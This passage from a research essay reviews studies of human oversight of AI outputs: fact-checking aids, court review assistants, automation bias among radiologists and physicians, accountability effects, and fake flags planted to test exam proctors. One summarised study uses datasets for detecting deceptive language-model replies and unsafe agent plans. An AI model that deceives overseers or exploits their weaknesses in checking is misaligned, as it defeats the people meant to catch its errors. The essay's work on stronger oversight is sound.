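Links work less well when the AI has overlooked something. If the AI misses an answer to an opposing argument in the essay's last paragraph, it has no passage to link to, and the marker has to read the whole essay to catch the error. The AI also chooses which passages to link, so a marker who reads only those won't notice if the writer contradicts them on the next page.

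### Evidence with and without the AI's conclusion

Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, mentioned earlier because showing evidence alone worked well in them, come close to comparing these two screens. The assistant in *Human-AI Complementarity* split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score, so the researchers could show people some parts of its output and hide others.

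They focused on 280 sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model, about which the assistant was least confident. Its verdict was right for 60.5% of them. An average of 72 people took part in each of ten versions of the experiment, and nobody took part in more than one. The accuracy of five of the versions was:

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
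| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts | 64.9% |

Only the version with quotations and no verdict was significantly better than no assistance. Its lead over the version with reasoning and a verdict was not significant, but the two versions' results differed greatly depending on whether the AI was right. People shown the reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. The overall average implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong, compared with about 61% for people without assistance. People shown only quotations were right 79% of the time when the AI was right and 64% of the time when it was wrong.

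Adding the reasoning and verdict to the quotations therefore raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the addition would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong in fewer than about 27% of cases. This fits the researchers' observation that some of the more directive forms of assistance did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. On those sentences, though, the AI alone was more accurate than people with any form of assistance.

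When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its verdict and confidence score did significantly worse than unassisted people, even though its confidence was never above 62% on these sentences.

The way the researchers chose which reasoning to show may have made it especially misleading. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. From the outputs that supported that verdict, they showed the one that a model trained on human preferences rated highest. When the majority verdict was wrong, people therefore saw the highest-rated argument for it.

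Every form of assistance, including the quotations, also made people slower. The quotations may have helped by making a check more likely to find an error. An organisation with a fixed budget would have to decide whether six points of accuracy on hard cases is worth the extra hours.

Money did not solve the problem, unlike in the maze experiments. The researchers offered some participants a bonus worth an hour's pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus raised unassisted people's accuracy from 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still misled. One possible reason is that extra effort helps more reliably in a maze, where a careful person can always find the mistake. Another is that many participants may have thought they could not reach 80%.

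### Opposing arguments, alternative answers and critiques

The DeepMind researchers tested whether a second argument for the other side would correct the misleading effect of a single persuasive one. They showed people one AI output that called a sentence accurate and another that called it inaccurate. People who saw both did no worse than unassisted people when the AI's main verdict was wrong, but no better when it was right. The opposing argument seems to have cancelled the first one's persuasive effect without helping people decide whether the sentence was accurate.

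This was a weak form of debate. Neither side answered the other, the researchers had not trained the model to argue for an assigned side, and people had to read twice as much text as in any other version of the experiment. Other experiments have found that debate helps when the AI knows something the judge doesn't. There is less reason to expect that benefit in essay marking, because the marker has the whole essay.

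Showing several answers has a similar appeal, because the right one may be on the list even when the AI's top answer is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deceptive replies by language models and unsafe plans by AI agents. People saw up to three answers in random order, each with a short rationale, but did not see the AI's confidence or ranking. The researchers took the most common answer from three people as the human judgement.

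Overall, human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with it. But it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that the AI model Sonnet got wrong on its own, and rose by 7.3 points on questions Sonnet got right.

People also often failed to pick the right answer from the list. When the AI's top choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on a dataset about conversations and values. Choosing at random from three answers would have given 33%. People couldn't see the AI's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Either the rationale for the wrong answer was more convincing, or whatever led the AI to the wrong answer also misled them.

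Another of their methods divided each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers the AI was confident about and left the rest to the person. On one dataset about cultural knowledge, it answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed answers instead of supplying them. This is similar to the pre-selected approval discussed earlier. With this method, accuracy on questions that a Gemini model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

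Both methods also made people less likely to recognise an unsafe plan. People identified 89.7% of unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the list of answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. Their accuracy on safe plans rose. Together, these changes suggest that assistance made people more inclined to call a plan safe, which is undesirable if missing an unsafe plan is the worse mistake.

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so the results don't show that the assistance caused these changes. To judge whether the AI was wrong, they used answers it gave separately, which could differ from the advice people saw. On some datasets, those separate answers came from a model with web search, which the assistants lacked. The figures are therefore a reason for caution about these methods, but they don't measure precisely how much harm the methods do.

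Unlike an explanation, which defends an answer, a critique looks for faults in it. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques for human evaluators, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) developed CriticGPT to find bugs in code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. Models that find more real faults also tend to invent more false ones.

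A critique that points to a particular line or sentence gives the reviewer something to check, unlike a general comment such as "the reasoning is weak." A critique that misses a fault can lead to the same omission error as the flight aid that failed to announce an event, because the reviewer may assume that nothing is wrong when no fault is mentioned.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still proposes showing critiques to human raters, but warns that people "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. More recent work has focused on material people can test. Shi and colleagues suggest that as AI systems become more capable, they may need to provide evidence, tests or smaller questions that let people assess answers they couldn't have produced themselves.

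### Links to evidence in court filings

A court experiment gives the most encouraging result for verdicts with linked evidence. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, an American court can rule for the plaintiff by default. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases to its staff each year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted default judgment, and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused the request.

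Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks whether a case meets seven legal requirements. It marks each part of a requirement as satisfied or not satisfied, gives a short explanation, and links to the relevant quotations or tables, which it highlights in the original filing. It extracts the quotations and confirms that each one appears in the filing before writing its explanation. The researchers cite Fok and Weld's work as a reason for this design.

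Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the reviews used the assistant. With the assistant, students' accuracy on the average requirement was about 5.3 percentage points higher, and they spent about 13 seconds (26%) less on it.

Worledge and colleagues report that assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes, which were fairly rare (about 100 out of 1,428 recommendations, based on its published accuracy rates). Students without the assistant tended to do slightly better where the AI was wrong, so its wrong recommendations did mislead some students. But that loss was smaller than the gain from correct recommendations, and on six of the seven requirements assisted students were at least slightly more accurate than the AI alone.

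The task probably explains much of this. The largest gains were on the date of the last payment, the balance of the debt and the debtor's address. Each is a specific fact somewhere in about 55 pages of filings, so finding it takes a long search but confirming it takes seconds. The gain was not statistically significant for establishing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning.

The interface also made mistakes easier to catch. Reviewers could trust that a quotation was genuine and see it in context, and they decided each part of a requirement separately instead of approving the whole case at once. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues that also suggests that directing readers to the source helps. In that experiment, 206 law students worked about 30% faster with AI highlights in legal complaints, with no measured loss of quality, but AI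 summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

The court experiment can't show how much the links contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The training, the printed reference materials and the generous time limit may also have helped students catch mistakes.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, not from finding more defects. On the three requirements with the largest gains, the published rates imply that unassisted students wrongly marked a requirement as unmet about 93 times, and assisted students about 41 times. Missed defects fell only from about 12 to 10. A quotation can prove that a payment date is in the filings, but not that one is missing. A court that mainly wants to stop unjustified judgments would gain less from this assistance than the accuracy figures suggest.

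The pattern was the opposite for one requirement, that a plaintiff not ask for more than the original complaint allowed. To check this, students had to compare amounts in two documents. Assisted students caught about 17 of 18 defects and unassisted students about 11, but the assisted group also raised about five more false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Withheld advice and repeated use

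An AI can also advise on some cases and stay silent on others, which researchers call abstention. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group knew their AI would advise selectively, but the researchers chose at random when it would stay silent. Participants did not learn whether their decisions were right.

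Selective advice made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more likely to accept the advice they received. It tended to have the opposite effect on people who considered themselves less knowledgeable. When the AI advised every time, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on, and selective advice reduced this decline.

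Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of reconciling advice with one's own judgement, which selective advice seemed to reduce for the self-described experts. Alternatively, people may have assumed that an AI that gives advice only some of the time must be more reliable when it does. That assumption would have been false here, because the AI withheld advice at random.

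The advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. With an AI that makes mistakes, the same increase in acceptance could lead reviewers to accept more wrong advice. A real system would also be more likely to withhold its answer when its confidence was low, which would change the errors that reviewers see. If the AI in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks had withheld its answers on the 25 of 50 reviews where it was least confident, it would have withheld seven of its eight wrong answers. People would have had to judge those 25 reviews unaided, and would have seen one wrong answer among the other 25, where the AI's high confidence gave them the least reason to expect it.

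Any of these effects may change as people get used to a system. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarises his own research on two kinds of assistance, direct answers and support for deliberation. He reports that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors the system later made. The article doesn't give the size of the effect. It also doesn't establish whether people had lost the ability to spot errors or had reasonably stopped looking after a long run of good answers, as the checking-cost model would predict.

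The DeepMind researchers found that the best form of assistance also depends on how practised the reviewers are. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of people, accuracy without assistance on the 280 hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now reduced accuracy to 70.0%. The AI was right only 60.5% of the time, so following it lowered accuracy more for people who had become better at the task.

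An organisation that tests a review screen on new staff may therefore choose one that hinders them a few months later. The law students in the court experiment were new to the task and used the assistant for only one session, so their results have the same limitation. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court of how the assistant affects reviews over time.

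## Studies of professional reviewers: expertise, accountability and the AI label

Instead of fixing a poor review screen, an organisation could hire more experienced reviewers, train reviewers in how AI systems fail, or hold them responsible for their mistakes. In the model of checking costs, experience should make a check more likely to find an error, training should correct the reviewer's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, and accountability should increase what the reviewer loses by passing an error. The model multiplies these quantities, so holding reviewers responsible achieves little if they can't recognise errors when they look.

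### Experience

The best-known evidence on experience comes from *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with a suggested rating beside each one. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

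| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over the last 40 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the published rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been correct on 70% of those mammograms, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than the fake AI, and only slightly.

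The inexperienced radiologists overruled about 20% of the AI's right suggestions, so they weren't simply copying it. They reached the correct rating about as often when the suggestion was wrong, which suggests that they could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. They may also have replaced some wrong suggestions with other wrong ratings, which these figures don't count. Very experienced radiologists overruled right suggestions slightly less often and corrected more than twice as many wrong ones. Their advantage was therefore better sensitivity. If they had merely distrusted the AI more, they would have overruled more of its right suggestions too.

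The drops in the table overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. The higher figure in each row comes from mammograms with a correct suggestion, not from radiologists working alone. A fall of 60 points therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

The study shows that bad advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens at work, partly because the study was a simulation. The researchers decided which suggestions would be wrong, whereas a real model's errors tend to fall on particular kinds of image, which radiologists might find easier or harder to recognise. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings. An AI that is wrong in 30% of cases is also, as Sánchez notes, far worse than the systems in clinical use. If it were wrong in 2% of cases, a 60-point drop on those cases would lower overall accuracy by 1.2 points.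 Radiologists could still catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the experiment, because people tend to miss rare targets, or a larger share, because they would be responsible for a patient.

In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), both with and without AI findings. Some of the findings were false alarms, in which the AI had marked a harmless variation in an artery's shape. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI, but only 23% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

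Without the AI, the three groups had done almost equally well on those scans. Experience therefore seems to have helped readers resist bad advice even where it didn't improve their unaided judgement. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and nine readers split by experience are too few to represent their profession.

Professionals also make omission errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The test set contained unusually many AI errors, so these rates, too, may not match those in a clinic, but they show that professional readers can take the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is there.

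### Training in the weaknesses of AI

Teaching reviewers that AI systems make convincing mistakes takes less time than gaining twenty years of experience. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had already completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically.

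Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Other physicians, who didn't know which group anyone was in, then scored the quality of the participants' reasoning.

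The group given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the first group and 90.5% in the second. Only half of the first group's recommendations contained errors, so each error probably had a larger effect than these averages show. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the flawed recommendations cut the rate of correct diagnoses on the other three from about 90% to 62%.

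The training may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also had no group without AI. The control group received sound advice on all six cases, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect help that the other group didn't get rather than harm from the errors.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again used AI-trained physicians but varied what they saw on screen. The 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three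 language models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most direct evidence here that a better interface can help in ways that training has not. We can't tell from the trial whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. The test also favoured the traffic light, because other models can often detect an error that a researcher has inserted into one model's answer. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green and the physician will get no warning.

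### Experts who ignore good advice

Professionals can also trust themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. According to *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, the main reasons were overconfidence and correlation neglect. Overconfident radiologists give too little weight to good predictions that contradict their own readings. Correlation neglect means treating the AI's opinion as independent when it rests on much of the same evidence as their own.

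Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right 80% of the time about whether a lung is healthy, and that healthy and unhealthy lungs are equally common. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, their agreement adds no information and they are right only 80% of the time. A radiologist who wrongly assumes independence will be too confident when the AI agrees with their mistake, even if they give its advice too little weight when it disagrees.

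Physicians given a language model may fail to use good advice in the same way. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians gained so little from the model. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked it poor questions.

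Angelova and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness among judges in a bail court, 90% of whom performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most evidently had not learned from experience when to disagree. A judge cannot check a prediction about someone's future conduct the way a radiologist can re-examine a scan, and gets only partial feedback on whether the decision was right.

### Whether the AI label changes the review

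Reviewers might also judge a verdict differently because an AI produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether they attributed the grade to a colleague or to an algorithm.

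They also varied the direction of the error. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the same suggestion was too lenient. Teachers then entered the grade they thought fair. Their average distance from the right grade, in points, was as follows:

| Suggested grade | Colleague's label | Algorithm's label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
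|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of a harsh error in place when they thought an algorithm had made it. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label had no clear effect on lenient suggestions, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of the same size. A combined analysis of all the teachers provides better evidence of an asymmetry, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient suggestions.

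The label's effect was much smaller than the errors that teachers left under either label. The suggested grade was 3 points off, and even when it carried a colleague's name, teachers' final grades were 1.4 or 1.9 points away from a grade they could have worked out by counting the correct answers. Anchoring probably explains some of this. But no group graded without a suggestion, and some teachers may have disagreed that each answer was worth two points.

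Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. They estimate that the algorithm's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader's ability after entering their own grade, so those who had let the 5 stand had a reason to rate the grader highly. The paper also reports that teachers considered the algorithm less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with its interpretation that the 73% results from the algorithm seeming more able.

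The effect on harsh grades was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It was not significant among older teachers, those without postgraduate degrees, science teachers or those less sure of their skills. The differences between these groups are uncertain, and the sample was unusual. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that 8% of the teachers had doctorates, compared with about 2% of all Greek teachers. Still, the results give an organisation no reason to assume that people comfortable with technology will review it more strictly.

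Experience helped the radiologists, but years of teaching made no significant difference for the teachers, probably because the tasks differed. A radiologist needs experience to see that a suggested rating doesn't fit the image, whereas every teacher could see from the list of correct answers that the grade was wrong. The teachers then had to be willing to overrule it, and more years in a classroom may not make them more willing. They were sceptical of AI grading in general (their average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5), but that didn't guarantee they would overrule a wrong grade.

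The label may matter even less in medicine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), which Sánchez cites, incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Relabelling an AI's verdict as a colleague's would be dishonest, and on this evidence it would do little to stop reviewers from following incorrect advice.

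### Accountability, pay and embarrassment

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed up their flight experiment by testing accountability. Participants made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In both cases, people had to answer for results that they could improve by checking the gauges.

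Making people answer for their use of AI had a different effect in David Almog's *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, where it made them less willing to switch to the AI's answer. Almog had 220 online workers classify blurred photographs with help from an AI that they knew was 85% accurate. All of them expected a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, and half also expected the caller to compare their use of the AI with other people's. That half got 78.2% of answers right, compared with 80.9% in the control group. Anyone who always adopted the AI's answer would have scored about 85%.

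The prospect of review did not make people more careful. Their first answers were no more accurate, and they spent no longer deciding whether to switch to the AI's answer. Almog estimates that they replaced advice that was right 85% of the time with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. Forty-two of the 110 people in this group said the coming call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 in the control group.

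In the model of rejection, the review made approval less attractive and so lowered the threshold for rejecting. This did harm because the AI was usually right, but it might have prevented mistakes with a less accurate AI. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was concentrated among participants who were not white, which is a reason to check whether monitoring affects some staff more than others. Almog expects stronger effects at work, where people know those who judge them, but the experiment included no professionals or lasting relationships.

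Too little motivation can also lead people to accept an AI's answer without thinking. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that two academics at the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" in February 2026 to describe a person who "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". The definition fits a proctor who upholds every flag without opening the recordings better than it fits the Greek teachers, who on average moved away from the suggested grade, but not far enough.

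The term describes a behaviour but doesn't explain it. If people surrender because thinking isn't worth the effort, then paying them for accuracy should help. It did in the maze experiments, but it didn't help consistently in Beck and colleagues' study, and it didn't help DeepMind's fact-checkers when they faced a persuasive wrong verdict.

Professional liability can also push a reviewer toward either accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a right one. Where the reviewer has no realistic chance of catching the error, blaming them mainly protects whoever designed the system. In a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes, Madeleine Clare Elish called the person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car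 that absorbs the force of a crash.

### Which error each remedy may increase

| Remedy | What it may improve | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experienced reviewers | Detection of errors that take skill to see | Wrongful rejection, if they overrate their own judgement |
| Choosing people sceptical of AI | Detection, when the AI is often wrong | Wrongful rejection |
| Choosing people confident with technology | No benefit shown | False acceptance of harsh verdicts |
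| Teaching that AI makes mistakes | Unknown, for lack of an untrained comparison | Wrongful rejection, if it teaches only suspicion |
| Accountability for correct decisions | Effort spent on checking | Whichever error is less likely to come to light |
| Accountability for using AI | Resistance to a bad AI | Wrongful rejection |

Reviewers' skills may also fade when they work with AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that detects growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of cases before its introduction and 22.4% after. The study compared only three months before with three months after and was not randomised, so a change in patients could explain the fall. If the AI did cause it, organisations that rely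 on skilled reviewers will need to give them regular work without the AI, as airlines encourage pilots to sometimes fly by hand.

Training looks more promising when it teaches reviewers what they know that the AI doesn't. Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child protection workers who decided whether to send an investigator to a reported family. The workers learned that the algorithm used only the family's background, while they also had the details of the call. Their managers encouraged them to consult the algorithm in team meetings, which may have removed any embarrassment about using it. Decisions improved, in contrast to the results from bail courts and radiology. The study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the managers' encouragement, but an employer could copy both without making reviewers more suspicious of every verdict.

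An employer can hold reviewers accountable for correct decisions only if it finds out which decisions were correct, and some mistakes are more likely to be reported than others. If a proctoring company hears only from candidates who appeal, its proctors will learn to fear upholding a false flag and will dismiss more of the true ones. If it hears only from universities that have admitted a cheat, its proctors will learn to fear missing one and will uphold more false flags. The company can correct this only by checking a sample of both upheld and dismissed flags, including those that nobody has complained about.

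## Errors planted in working review systems

A proctoring company can recheck a sample of its flags, but a second look at an ambiguous recording may not show whether the flag was right. Planting errors avoids this problem. The company attaches a false flag to a session it already believes to be honest and puts it in the queue with the day's real work. If a proctor upholds the flag, the company knows that this is a false acceptance.

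Agreement rates can't show whether reviewers catch errors, because a careful proctor and a careless one may uphold the same share of flags, even though only the careless one will uphold most of the planted false flags. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a checklist can confirm that reviewers have had training and have a stop button, but only a test can show whether they detect wrong outputs. They also warn that such tests are expensive and that the results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

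### Fake flags in the Duolingo English Test

Belzak and colleagues ran such a test on the Duolingo proctors who review flags for copied answers. In each of two periods, they randomly selected 170 finished sessions in which the keystroke model had raised no flag, proctors had found no misconduct, and nobody had escalated the case as borderline. They attached a fake copy-typing flag to each session and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work. The proctors did not know that any flags were fake. The candidates already had their certified scores, so a wrong decision could not affect them.

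In the first period, from 30 January to 13 February 2025, proctors rejected only half of the fake flags. Ortmann Lee (2026) reports in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk about the experiment, that these proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's own accuracy measures. Both results are possible because a proctor can pass an accuracy test by upholding almost every flag if most of the flags in it are true.

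Duolingo revised its proctoring guidelines on 28 March, and the researchers repeated the experiment with a different set of 170 sessions from 15 to 31 July. They also looked at how proctors handled the flags that the model raised in ordinary use before and after the revision.

| | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake flags rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine flags rejected | 9% | 13% |

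Both increases were statistically significant. The figures for fake flags are estimates for a typical proctor, from a statistical model that accounts for each proctor having reviewed several fake flags. If proctors differed widely, the share of all fake flags rejected in the second period would have been somewhat closer to half than the estimate.

The original guidelines listed irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements as signs for proctors to look for. Irregular typing is nearly the same signal the AI used, so finding it gave a proctor little independent evidence that the flag was correct. Someone who has just read that the typing is suspicious can probably find an odd pause or burst in any recording of a person writing in a second language.

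The revised guidelines dropped irregular typing and added the presence of an external resource. They also required proctors to see independent evidence of suspicious behaviour in the video before applying the flag. According to Ortmann Lee, the company changed neither the model nor the screen, which makes this one of the simplest remedies tried.

Because the edits were introduced together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Proctors still upheld 29% of the fake flags, which were in sessions where earlier proctors had found nothing wrong. Eye and body movements are hard to interpret, since a candidate who looks away to think can resemble one who is reading notes.

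### Differences by nationality

The fake flags also exposed a problem that agreement rates would have hidden. Belzak and colleagues compared the three largest groups of candidates:

| Candidates | Rejected, original guidelines | Rejected, revised guidelines | Number of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western (American, Canadian, French) | 68% | 87% | 25, then 30 |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% | 28, then 17 |
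| Indian | 40% | 58% | 15, then 19 |

Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld about four in five fake flags against Chinese candidates and about one in three against Western ones (p < .001). After the revision, the gap fell from 50 percentage points to 16 and was no longer statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the gap had closed because the second period included only 17 Chinese candidates.

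The gap between Western and Indian candidates was 28 points before the revision and 29 after, and only the second gap was statistically significant. The paper's abstract associates the new guidelines with more consistent decisions across groups, which is true for Chinese candidates but not for Indian ones. Its discussion also calls the improvement for Western candidates significant, although the results section gives p = .104.

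Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and candidates may be responsible. About 46% of proctors came from the Americas and 24% from Europe, but only 13% from Asia. Proctors may also have believed that cheating was more common among some nationalities and so demanded less evidence against those candidates. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

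Proctors rejected more flags of both kinds after the revision, so they may simply have become more suspicious. Suppose, to begin with, that every genuine flag was right. Rejecting a fake flag is then a hit and rejecting a genuine one is a false alarm, and the formulas for d′ and c give:

Original: d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.09) ≈ 1.34, and c ≈ 0.67

Revised: d′ = z(0.71) − z(0.13) ≈ 1.68, and c ≈ 0.29

On this assumption, proctors became better at telling fake flags from genuine ones and less reluctant to reject. (If c describes acceptance instead, as in *Beyond AI advice*, it moves from −0.67 to −0.29.) The 0.34 rise in d′ is uncertain, because sampling error in the fake flags alone gives it a margin of about ±0.27.

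Some of the genuine flags must have been false, though, and proctors were right to reject those. Suppose the share of false flags was the same in both periods, and that proctors treated them just as they treated the fake ones. The number of wrong decisions per 1,000 genuine flags would then be:

| False flags among the 1,000 | Wrong decisions, original guidelines | Wrong decisions, revised guidelines |
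|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 130 |
| 100 | 90 | 88 |
| 180 | 90 | 54 |

If 18% of the flags were false, catching 50% of them before the new guidelines and 71% after would account for nearly all of the rejections, and the guidelines would have led proctors to dismiss almost no additional true flags. If none were false, proctors dismissed another 40 true flags per 1,000 with no benefit. The new guidelines reduce total errors if more than about 9.5% of flags are false. If accusing an honest candidate is five times as bad as missing a cheat, they are worthwhile when more than about 3% of flags are false.

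The true share is unknown, as Belzak and colleagues acknowledge, and they recommend adding simulated or confirmed cases of cheating to future studies. Logged rejections are a poor substitute, because a proctor can reject a flag even when the AI is right. Ortmann Lee gives the example of Duolingo's headphone detector, which used to come with a single yes-or-no question. Proctors who saw a hearing aid answered no to avoid penalising the candidate, and the log then counted a correct detection as a mistake. Her solution is to ask separately whether the detection was right and whether the candidate broke a rule.

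The keystroke model's own false flags are also likely to be harder to reject than the planted ones. The sessions selected for planted flags had an average model score equivalent to about a 0.2% chance of copying, so the typing in them was probably unremarkable. The model's own false flags are triggered by typing that really is unusual. Proctors may therefore uphold more than half of them under guidelines that accept irregular typing as evidence.

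A more basic weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign proctors to the two sets of guidelines. Five months passed between the two rounds, the test's visual design changed, and some proctors had probably gained experience. The sessions in the two rounds had similar scores from the keystroke model, but they could have differed in other ways. Giving each version to half of the proctors during the same two weeks would have removed most of these doubts, provided the two groups didn't discuss the guidelines with each other. I still think the guidelines were probably the main cause, because they addressed the fault so directly, but the design can't establish this.

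### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have planted targets in routine work for much longer. Most screeners seldom see a real bomb or gun in luggage, and people tend to miss rare targets. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, screeners get a feedback message when they find a projected weapon, miss one, or raise an alarm with no projection on the screen.

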